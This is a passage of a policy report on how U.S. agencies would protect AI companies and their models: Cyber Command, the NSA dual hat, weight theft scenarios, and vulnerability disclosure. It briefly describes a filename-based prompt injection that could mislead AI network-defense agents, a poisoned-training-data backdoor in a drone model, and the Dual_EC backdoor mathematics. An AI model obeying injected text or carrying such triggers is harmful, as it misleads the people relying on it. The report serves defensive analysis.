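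For these reasons, approval is a political decision as well as a technical one. Rudd said the administration's new *Cyber Strategy for America* gave the command "additional operational latitude", but diplomacy can also reduce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary reportedly ordered a one-day pause in offensive operations against Russia in March 2025, though the Pentagon reportedly denied it. An AI company can't base its security plan on an operation that the president may postpone for diplomatic reasons, such as a summit.

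### The command's own AI work

In its fiscal 2023 defense act, Congress told Cyber Command to draw up a five-year plan for AI. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024) describes more than 100 activities, starting with over 60 pilot projects and 26 other initiatives. The command created an AI task force within the Cyber National Mission Force in April 2024 to carry out the plan. GovCIO Media & Research's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* lists the task force's three areas as AI tools for military operations, countering AI threats, and helping the rest of the national security establishment adopt AI.

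"Countering AI threats" can mean protecting AI systems or defending ordinary networks against hackers who use AI, which is a separate and growing problem. Cyber Command's budget gives a better idea of its priorities. The command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" project in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). It expects to need $124 million in 2028, then about $50 million a year. This pattern suggests a short period of building, after which the running costs may move to other budgets. The 2027 request equals less than 2 percent of the $7.7 billion that, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon requested for cyberspace operations that year.

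The table sorts the project's main parts, along with two other activities, by whether they secure AI.

| Activity | Does it secure AI? |
|---|---|
| Sifting large collections of data to track foreign hackers | No, it uses AI for intelligence |
| Finding targets and planning attacks | No, it uses AI for offense |
| Analyzing malicious software from hunt-forward missions | Indirectly, if the software's authors also attack AI companies |
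| AI assurance, or checking that AI systems can be trusted | Yes |
| Defending the military networks that models run on | Yes, as part of general network defense |
| The Army's planned protection team of AI agents | Indirectly, by defending networks |

AI assurance shares its budget category with command-and-control software, model training and staff development, so its share could be tens of millions of dollars or almost nothing. Sutton named it as a Pentagon concern in April, when she told the House that models could be compromised at every point in their supply chains, from poisoned training data to tampering at deployment, but most of her testimony on AI was about adopting it quickly.

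The agents come from Army Cyber Command, one of the service components that supply Cyber Command's forces. Its Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Such a team could watch far more machines than people can, but it would also be a new AI system to protect. For example, an intruder could leave a file whose name says that administrators have already checked the machine. A human analyst would be suspicious, but an agent that reads thousands of file names an hour might treat the name as an instruction and move on.

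It isn't clear who would be responsible for preventing that. In September 2026 the command appointed Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green, formerly head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as its second chief AI officer. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that current and former officials could not say where the command's AI work was centered, in contrast with the NSA, which has its security center. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one official said. Scattered pilots are a reasonable way to find out what works, but they secure AI poorly because each team chooses its own models and permissions, and an attacker needs only one team to have chosen badly. The joint task force on classified networks gets most of its technical expertise from the NSA, which suggests that the command depends on the agency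 here as well.

### One officer, two agencies

From its start in 2010, Cyber Command depended on the NSA's people, equipment and secret access to foreign networks. Placing both organizations under one officer, an arrangement known as the dual hat, gave the command the use of these resources. A War on the Rocks article describes the early command as little more than an arm of the NSA, supplying the legal authority the agency lacked for operations it had the skill to carry out. The article also says that nobody intended the dual hat to be permanent.

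President Barack Obama tried to end the shared leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command in 2016. He wanted "separate leaders who are able to devote themselves to each organization's respective mission" (Edwards, 2016, *Obama Moves to End 'Dual-Hat' Leadership of Cybercom, NSA*). Congress had just made this harder with section 1642 of the defense act for fiscal 2017. As Lawfare explains, the two agencies must share a leader until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff both certify that a split would not create an unacceptable risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness. They must also certify six more specific conditions. In outline, each agency must have adequate infrastructure of its own, and the command must have working command-and-control systems, sufficient tools, the means to gather intelligence for its operations, places to train and rehearse, and a fully capable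 mission force.

Before Trump's second term, his advisers considered giving Cyber Command and the NSA separate leaders. In April 2025, Trump abruptly fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both, and dismissed Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA. Lieutenant General William Hartman was acting chief of both for the next 11 months. During that time the administration dropped the idea of a split because officials thought it would take up to three years to separate the organizations and three more to rebuild them, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. Defense Secretary Hegseth kept the right to reconsider.

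Trump passed over Hartman and in December nominated Rudd, then second in command of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026) noted that Rudd had little direct experience of cyber operations. Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, held up the nomination amid concern over that inexperience and Rudd's grasp of the limits on surveillance. The Senate confirmed him on March 10, 2026, by 71 votes to 29. The vacancy exposed a weakness of the dual hat, since a president who fires one officer leaves two agencies without a permanent head.

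#### Speed and shared intelligence

Supporters of a shared leader say that cyber operations depend on intelligence, so whoever orders the operations should also control the intelligence. According to a passage that Haugh quoted and the Congressional Research Service reproduced, a 2022 study for the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence concluded that protecting the country would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. Most of Congress seems to agree. Representatives Don Bacon and Ro Khanna, the senior Republican and Democrat on the relevant House subcommittee, both oppose a split, according to MeriTalk. A former official quoted by Lawfare predicted that under separate leaders "the bureaucratic walls will go up" and the NSA would stop giving the command what it needs.

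In the example of the 30-day theft, the NSA reads a message on the ninth day that reveals the foreign server. If one officer runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, he can decide that night whether to use the information, and the command's operators may already know the server from the NSA's work. If each had its own leader, the two would have to negotiate, and if they failed to agree, the dispute would go to the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence while the copying continued.

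#### Competing priorities

Opponents reply that one person cannot do both jobs well. According to The Record, some in the intelligence agencies also think Cyber Command takes resources from the NSA, and others dislike having a uniformed officer run the country's largest spy agency. The Heritage Foundation's *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* describes another argument from the Obama years, that separating those who collect intelligence from those who attack would help prevent abuse.

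In the AI example, a quick decision could also be a bad one if it makes the NSA lose sight of thieves who are planning to rob three other companies. If the NSA and Cyber Command had separate leaders, someone of equal rank could argue for waiting, but under a single leader the argument takes place among his subordinates, and the outcome depends on which of his two jobs he cares about more. Rudd, a career soldier, told senators that his first priority was speed, and his NSA reorganization reportedly aims to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. This doesn't make him hostile to protecting AI companies, but their safety will have to compete with several battlefield needs for his attention.

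The dual hat helps in the rare case when officials discover a theft in time to interrupt it. It matters much less for guidance, staff vetting, red-team exercises and warnings, which the NSA could provide just as well under its own director, who might have more time for them. These slower measures probably protect more models, because they work against thieves nobody has noticed.

The dual hat is unlikely to change soon. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025) interprets the fiscal 2026 defense bill's protection of the commander's authorities as preserving it. If officials are right that a split would take six years, one that began in 2027 would end in 2033. The NSA's reorganization may alter its relationship with Cyber Command sooner. Matishak found in September that even people familiar with the plan could not say how it would affect the two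 organizations' work together.

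## Who would do what if a foreign state tried to steal an AI model?

In this hypothetical theft, the company is invented, but the agencies and the federal plans are real. An American AI company has trained a model but has not released it, and a foreign intelligence service wants a copy of the weights. They take up four terabytes on servers in the company's own data center. Each agency's options would depend first on how well the company had protected the weights.

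### How hard the defense is

The usual standard for that protection comes from the research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

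| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Sign-in with more than a password, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centers, tracking of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
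| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection |

SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by states, but they differ in how badly the state wants the model. SL4 covers standard operations, of which the leading states can each run more than 100 a year, while SL5 covers the handful they care about most. Stealing an unreleased frontier model could easily be one of those.

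At SL5, nobody may go near the weights unsupervised. The hardware and software must come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier, and engineers must verify key hardware mathematically. The weights need eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. This isolation is difficult for a business, because a model that answers customers has to be connected to them. RAND therefore called for new devices that would run a model without exposing its weights, similar to the sealed units that banks use for their encryption keys.

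RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The list of measures suggests that a company would need this help because it cannot search classified files when it vets an engineer and does not know which software flaws a foreign service is keeping secret. Eight of the 38 methods of theft are also probably beyond criminals but not states, so a security team that has only dealt with criminals may not be looking for them.

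The specialists disagreed about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The government's record gives the pessimists some support. RAND's examples of breached organizations include American intelligence agencies. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos proved able to break into the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. Government help would make the company's model harder to steal, but theft would still be possible.

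Estimates put AI companies well short of SL5, the top level. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3. In a talk titled *Security*, the head of the nonprofit SL5 Task Force guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She noted that none of this is public. The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that neither Anthropic nor its competitors appear to be on track to stop states from stealing weights by 2027.

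These are informed guesses rather than audit results, but at least one incident fits them. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor, on the day the company began the model's limited release. The group reportedly used the model, which is less serious than copying it. The levels may also overstate the companies' security by now, since RAND based them on what attackers could do in 2024 and AI has since made less skilled hackers more capable.

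Suppose, then, that the company in the example is at SL3 and has added one measure from SL4, a hardware limit on outgoing data.

### Years before: research

The most useful work would have to start years before the theft, because some SL5 measures are hard to add to a finished data center. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that may one day need the highest protection to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

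DARPA could contribute most at this stage. AI Forge does not cover weight theft, but DARPA could pay one team to build the device that RAND asked for and another to try to get the weights out of it. Its director can approve such a program without a request from any company. But DARPA programs can last up to five years, so one that began in 2027 might not deliver a prototype until 2032, and a chip maker would still have to manufacture the device.

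The NSA could tell the designers, or at least those with security clearances, which kinds of weakness foreign intelligence services exploit. NIST, in the Commerce Department, could turn the results into a standard. Cyber Command has little to do this early except report what it learns about foreign hackers' methods.

Nobody in government is clearly in charge of getting a private data center to SL5. In 2025, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposed a national program to do this, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A private group is drafting a standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security leaders. The group can define what SL5 requires, but each company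 will decide whether to pay for it, and a company that spends two years rebuilding its data centers may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Months before: hardening, vetting and warning

The foreign intelligence service begins by studying the company's engineers and contractors. The NSA may learn some of this by intercepting the service's messages abroad. It can do that without a request from the company, but it needs the company's consent to test the company's defenses or help vet its staff. If a foreign officer approaches an engineer in California, the FBI is responsible for the case. CISA can pass on warnings through a group it runs with leading AI companies, which Horizon describes as part of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Cyber Command could disrupt the servers the foreign service is preparing to use, if the president or his delegate approves.

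The company is responsible for most of the hardening. It has to decide, for example, how many people may work with the weights, because a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit or deceive only one of them. Some of RAND's specialists insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a small number unnecessary or unworkable.

The warning might not reach the company. The federal plan for cyber incidents is Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Barack Obama signed in July 2016. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) requires the first agency that learns of an incident, including an imminent one, to rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. It has no similar rule about how soon someone must tell the company. The NSA, the FBI and CISA could each deliver the warning, so each could assume that another has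 done so. No agency has the job of checking whether the company acted on it.

PPD-41 also applies only to events on or through a computer network. If an engineer describes the training method to a foreign officer over dinner, that is not a cyber incident, so the directive's division of labor does not apply. The FBI would investigate, but nobody would automatically be responsible for helping the company repair the damage.

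### The intrusion: how long a theft takes

The intruders get in with a contractor's password, reach the servers that run the model, and begin copying the model file. Only the company can see activity on its own network, though the NSA might notice the file arriving on a foreign server that it already watches. Whether anyone has time to respond depends on how fast the intruders can transfer the file.

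Four terabytes is 32 trillion bits. Dividing that by the rate of the outgoing connection gives the time a full copy takes.

| Outgoing rate, in bits per second | Time to copy four terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 53 minutes |
| 1 billion | 9 hours |
| 100 million | 3.7 days |
| 10 million | 37 days |
| 1 million | About a year |

On an ordinary data center connection, the theft could finish before the security team had decided what to do. Limiting the connection to 10 million bits per second gives the company weeks to respond. The company can work within such a low limit because the model's answers are text, which takes up little space. If 2,000 employees use the model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they need 3.2 million bits per second in total, which leaves 6.8 million for the thieves.

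If the thieves use all the spare capacity, copying the model takes about 54 days and triples outgoing traffic, which should set off an alarm. To stay hidden, they might add only a tenth to normal traffic, but the copy would then take more than three years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

RAND's specialists argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. Their usefulness seems to depend on whether the model has been released. A million people may use a released model at once, which requires 1.6 billion bits per second, and a limit that high would let the whole file out in under six hours. A limit therefore protects an unreleased model much better than a popular one, unless the company divides the released model's traffic among many separately limited connections and keeps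 thieves from using more than a few of them.

The limit also has to cover every way out. It wouldn't stop someone from taking a second copy from a less protected server, or from carrying the model out on a drive. It also wouldn't protect the company's methods, because a 20-page description of how the engineers trained the model might take up 50 kilobytes, which would pass through the limit in 0.04 seconds. Methods are worth stealing even without the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

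Even 54 days may not be enough to detect the intruders. According to RAND, most of the more capable hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. A limit on outgoing data gives a company more time to catch a theft, but that time helps only if the company is looking for intruders.

### The first days after discovery

On the eleventh day, an analyst at the company asks why outgoing traffic has tripled. The thieves have copied about a fifth of the file and are copying nearly 2 percent more each day. The company can cut the connection at once, which would stop the copying but alert the thieves.

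The FBI may prefer to watch for a few days to learn who the thieves are. Waiting would do the company little harm if the analyst has found the only route out, because a quarter of the weights is nearly as useless to the thieves as a fifth. But if they have a second, faster route, they could steal the whole model while the FBI watches. The White House asked responders to balance investigation, national security and the victim's recovery, but didn't say who decides when these conflict. In practice the company would probably decide, because it controls the connection.

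PPD-41 is clearer about who leads the government's work:

- The FBI leads what the directive calls threat response, which means investigating, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and finding chances to disrupt the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now mainly through CISA, leads asset response, which means helping the victim repair its systems and finding others at risk.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.
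- The company handles the effects on its own business, including its customers, staff and legal duties.

DARPA would have no part in the response, and neither the NSA nor Cyber Command would lead any of it. The NSA would search the intelligence it has collected for the thieves' servers and give the results to the intelligence office and the FBI. It could also send specialists if the FBI asked. Cyber Command could disable the foreign server receiving the stolen model, with the approval that any such operation needs. Under the directive, agencies keep control of their own people, so the FBI could recommend an attack on the server but not order one.

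#### Who brings the agencies together

For serious cases, PPD-41 provides for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which the lead agencies and often the victim work together. The group forms automatically only if the victim is on Homeland Security's list of owners of infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. Otherwise, either National Security Council officials have to order it or at least two agencies have to ask for it. An AI company not on the list could therefore spend the first days dealing with each agency separately.

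It is also unclear which department would represent the company's industry. The annex to the White House directive, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), assigns information technology to Homeland Security and defense suppliers to the Pentagon, but has no separate category for AI. A frontier AI company with a military contract could belong to both, and the two departments might want different things because the Pentagon is also a customer waiting for the model.

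The theft would also be hard to rank. The government grades cyber incidents from level zero, "white", to level five, "black". Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. Stealing a model wouldn't cause a blackout, so officials might grade the theft orange, the level for a measurable effect on areas such as national security or the economy. Yet its lasting damage could exceed that of many incidents that do cause blackouts.

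#### An old plan and a weakened agency

The 2016 response plan predates both CISA, which Congress created in 2018, and the post of national cyber director at the White House. Nextgov reported in December 2025 that the administration intended to re-examine PPD-41. In November 2026 Matthews still described the plan as the country's framework, with an update that CISA had issued only as a draft in December 2024. PPD-41 therefore appears to remain in force, though the White House might not follow it in an actual incident.

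CISA would struggle to do its share. Besides its staff losses, it was on its third acting director by mid-2026, according to Horizon. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the administration had left the agency out of a new task force on AI. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. A theft of model weights would concern both this task force and the Cyber Response Group, the White House committee that PPD-41 puts in charge of policy for major incidents. Nobody has said publicly which of them would take the lead.

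### The aftermath

If nobody asks about the traffic and the thieves finish on the fifty-fourth day, Cyber Command cannot get the file back. The government still has to work out what the thieves can do with the model, warn the people at risk and punish those responsible.

No agency has a standing duty to assess the damage. The NSA may know how well the model can hack if its director has already tested it, and CAISI may know about other dangers, such as whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The company knows the model best but has reasons to play down the loss. Somebody would have to combine these accounts. The director of national intelligence would be a sensible choice, though PPD-41 does not explicitly assign the task. The NSA could also watch for signs that the foreign service is using the model. This would be easier if the company described what distinguishes the model's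 output, such as unusual phrases or mistakes that other models don't make.

Other companies may be slow to learn of the breach, because under PPD-41 the government generally leaves it to the victim to notify them and the public. A company that is about to raise money might prefer to wait, while a competitor that uses the same contractor remains exposed. CISA also has a duty to identify others at risk, so an official would have to choose between respecting the victim's wishes and protecting the competitor. CSIS proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, to help defenders recognize similar attacks, and later hand the routine work to a new federally funded research center. Such a system might have connected the contractor's stolen password with an earlier theft.

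If the model is good at hacking, fixing the software flaws it can find becomes urgent. The company could immediately give banks, utilities and software makers access to the model so they could look for the flaws themselves. Keeping the model secret would not protect anyone from the foreign service, but wider access would give criminals more chances to get it. The company would make this decision, probably with a good deal of advice from the White House. CISA and the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws would help distribute the fixes.

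The effect of the theft would depend partly on how far ahead the company was. According to CSIS, most assessments in 2026 held that China already had models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos or would have them in slightly less than a year. If China stole a model no better than Mythos, it might save a few months. Stealing a much stronger model would save more time, and that model's owner would have had more reason to pay for SL4 or SL5.

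Punishment would involve several departments. The Justice Department could indict the hackers, though they would probably never be tried in the United States. The Commerce Department could tighten export controls on advanced chips for the organizations running the stolen model. The president could approve a Cyber Command operation against those organizations' computers, or decide against it to protect a trade negotiation. DARPA could study how the thieves got past the company's defenses and start a research program, which would help companies targeted later.

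### A poisoned model in a military drone

The division of work is clearer when the model belongs to the military. Suppose a contractor trains a drone's camera model on photographs from a supplier, and a foreign intelligence service has secretly added several hundred in which trucks with a white stripe on the roof are labeled as farm equipment. The drones would then ignore any truck with such a stripe.

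DARPA would already have funded research on poisoned data through AI Forge, and its SABER program is to test attacks on a small drone. The Pentagon can use the contract to require tests of the finished model and records of where the photographs came from. The NSA's guidance describes how to keep such records, though they would not reveal data that was poisoned from the start.

When a unit reports that its drones keep flying past striped trucks, its commander can stop using them the same day, and the secretary of war can ground the whole fleet. Cyber Command's network defenders can check whether anyone altered the model after delivery. If other agencies use the same model on national security systems, the NSA director can order them to disconnect it. In June 2026, the president updated the rules for reporting incidents on such systems (Norris, *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity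 Rules for National Security Systems*). The FBI would investigate the supplier, and the contractor would remove the bad photographs and retrain the model. The secretary of war has authority over the drones, the contract and all three agencies, but in the theft from the AI company, no official below the president has authority over everyone involved.

Even in this case, it is unclear who would decide whether the drones' mistake is sabotage or ordinary bad training, and the Pentagon has no certified AI red team to which it could routinely send the question. The contractor may also have built its model on one downloaded from a commercial developer. If that model was already poisoned, the secretary can ground the drones but has no general power to make the developer repair it or tell its other customers.

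## Can an agency that breaks codes be trusted to protect AI companies?

The NSA secures American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same software. Suppose it finds a flaw in a remote-login program that an AI company in California and a foreign defense ministry both use. If the agency tells the program's maker, the maker can fix the flaw, which makes the company's model weights a little safer. But the ministry will install the same fix, and the NSA will lose a way in. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use the flaw to read the ministry's files, but the company stays exposed to anyone else who finds it.

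Much of the NSA's work with AI companies doesn't raise this conflict. When the agency learns that foreign spies have an engineer's password, it has no use for the password and wants the company to cancel it. The conflict arises when the NSA learns of something it could also use to break into systems, such as a software flaw or a weakness in a code. AI companies now produce a good deal of this knowledge because their models are so good at finding flaws.

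### How officials decide whether to disclose a flaw

The government makes these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" is government jargon for the agencies' competing interests in a flaw. An agency that discovers an undisclosed flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The other agencies then have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw.

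A board chaired by a White House official then decides. Its members come from the Pentagon (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. They vote if they can't agree, and an agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

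The charter gives the board four sets of criteria. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The other three sets cover the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, the risk to American companies, and the risk to relations with other countries. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the product's maker within seven working days where possible. The board reviews any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

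The charter doesn't assign weights to its criteria, and the decisions are secret. The charter also lets agencies keep a flaw out of the normal review if an agreement with a foreign government or a private company restricts what they may disclose. An AI company that shares a finding with the NSA under a confidentiality agreement, intending only to protect it from thieves, might therefore also keep it out of that review.

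The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rest could include the most dangerous ones, and the agency didn't say how long it had used the others before disclosing them. In its first public count, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but didn't say how many it had kept.

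Daniel, who ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that it must change because AI will find a flood of flaws. One reason to agree with him is that a board of ten agencies can't meet about each of several thousand flaws. AI also weakens the main argument for secrecy, which the NSA calls "nobody but us" and which holds that the agency can safely keep a flaw secret if no one else can find or use it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6 percent of them in a year. The figure must be higher now that anyone with a frontier model can search for flaws.

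### Dual_EC

The most damaging case against the NSA involves Dual_EC, a random-number generator that NIST, the civilian standards agency, approved in 2006 after the NSA had promoted it. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself *s* times gives a point written *s*P. Calculating *s*P is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to *s*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it calculates *s*Q and releases most of that point's first coordinate as its random output. It then calculates *s*P, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.

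Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number *e* and made P equal to *e*Q. This person sees one output and reconstructs the point *s*Q, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator held back. Multiplying the point by *e* gives

*e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P

and therefore the next secret number, from which all the later output follows. To anyone who doesn't know *e*, the generator looks sound.

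Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and put a back door in it. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never confirmed that it had *e*, though its research director conceded in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers had warned about it.

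The back door's design also let people other than the NSA exploit it. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, discovered that intruders had tampered with its firewall software. The software used Dual_EC, and in 2012 the intruders had replaced the point Q with one of their own. Because the design allowed this swap, they didn't need to find the NSA's secret number.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

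On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used the NSA's EternalBlue hacking tool to spread automatically between computers. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused perhaps $10 billion in damage.

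Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry struck, so organizations that hadn't installed it share the blame. But they would have had years to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it. The case is also a warning to AI companies because the NSA couldn't keep its own secrets. A company that gives the agency a list of its weak points, or a new way to break a code, is relying on the agency's ability to keep secrets as well as its intentions.

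### The other side of the record

In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades. The NSA advised on the design, and outside experts wrongly suspected it of planting a weakness in the tables that scramble the data. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack that follows small differences between messages through the scrambling, and DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had known of the attack 20 years earlier, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. A declassified NSA history credits the agency with helping to strengthen the tables.

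But according to the same history, the NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by trying every key. In the 1970s, hardly anyone but the NSA could have afforded a machine to do that. By 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, could build one for less than $250,000, and it found a key in 56 hours. DES is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it first appears, because the NSA closed a hole that a clever rival might have found but left one that only a rich government could use at the time.

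In a case made public in January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a signature, making a malicious program appear to come from a trusted company. The flaw would have been very useful for spying, but the NSA reported it instead of keeping it secret. It was also the first time the agency let Microsoft credit it publicly for reporting a flaw.

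### The cryptography findings of 2026

#### What is on the record

In late 2026, American AI companies told the NSA about discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", a more sensitive matter than a flaw in one product. The NSA, CISA and the White House's national cyber director announced the disclosure on December 2 and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA advised everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). These newer codes are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics from the old ones. The government was already pushing the change under an executive order of June 2026.

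The officials named no algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of codes behind most secure websites, was affected. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and five other companies backed the call to upgrade. Tsai quotes a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery.

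In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They also rescheduled the upgrade of their own systems, which had been several years away, for the first half of 2027.

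Telling the government first made sense. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw in days, but replacing a code means changing every server, phone and payment terminal that relies on it. If the companies had published their methods in the fall, attackers would have had years to use them. Upgrading also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read later.

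The NSA could do the same with foreign traffic, and the weaknesses remain useful to it until other governments upgrade. There is no public evidence that it has used them. By publicly urging the upgrade, the agency shortened the time it had to exploit them, the opposite of what it did with EternalBlue. It is harder to judge how much credit the agency deserves for this because no one has said when it first learned of the findings.

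#### What rests on unnamed sources

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Two sources told Reuters that Google had paused too, bringing its work nearly to a standstill in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026).

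The same sources said the NSA was considering new rules and had shown them to the companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in codes, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

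*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. It said the private talks went back to the summer. Some later accounts use stronger language than the reporting they are based on. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), for instance, says the NSA "directed", rather than "asked", the companies to limit their research.

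The NSA's December 8 denial doesn't settle the matter. The agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and told Lotz it was working with the companies on research "that improves national security". Those statements could both be true even if the NSA had asked for a pause only in codebreaking.

Two public remarks make some kind of request more likely. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about "who sees what when" in this field. In their joint statement, the companies promised safeguards to keep even their internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used codes, which narrows the research even if no one calls it a pause. The request is probably real, since several news organizations found sources for it. The proposed rules are less certain and may never take effect.

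### Would slowing the research help?

Altman called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" that the government should decide. VandeHei likened the NSA's role to a "secret regulatory regime" but judged the coordination "smart, proactive thinking". He reported that intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. The risk of theft is the best argument for a pause, which would delay the discovery of methods that could be stolen. A method for breaking a code may fit on a few pages, and outside estimates put the companies' security well below what it takes to stop a determined state.

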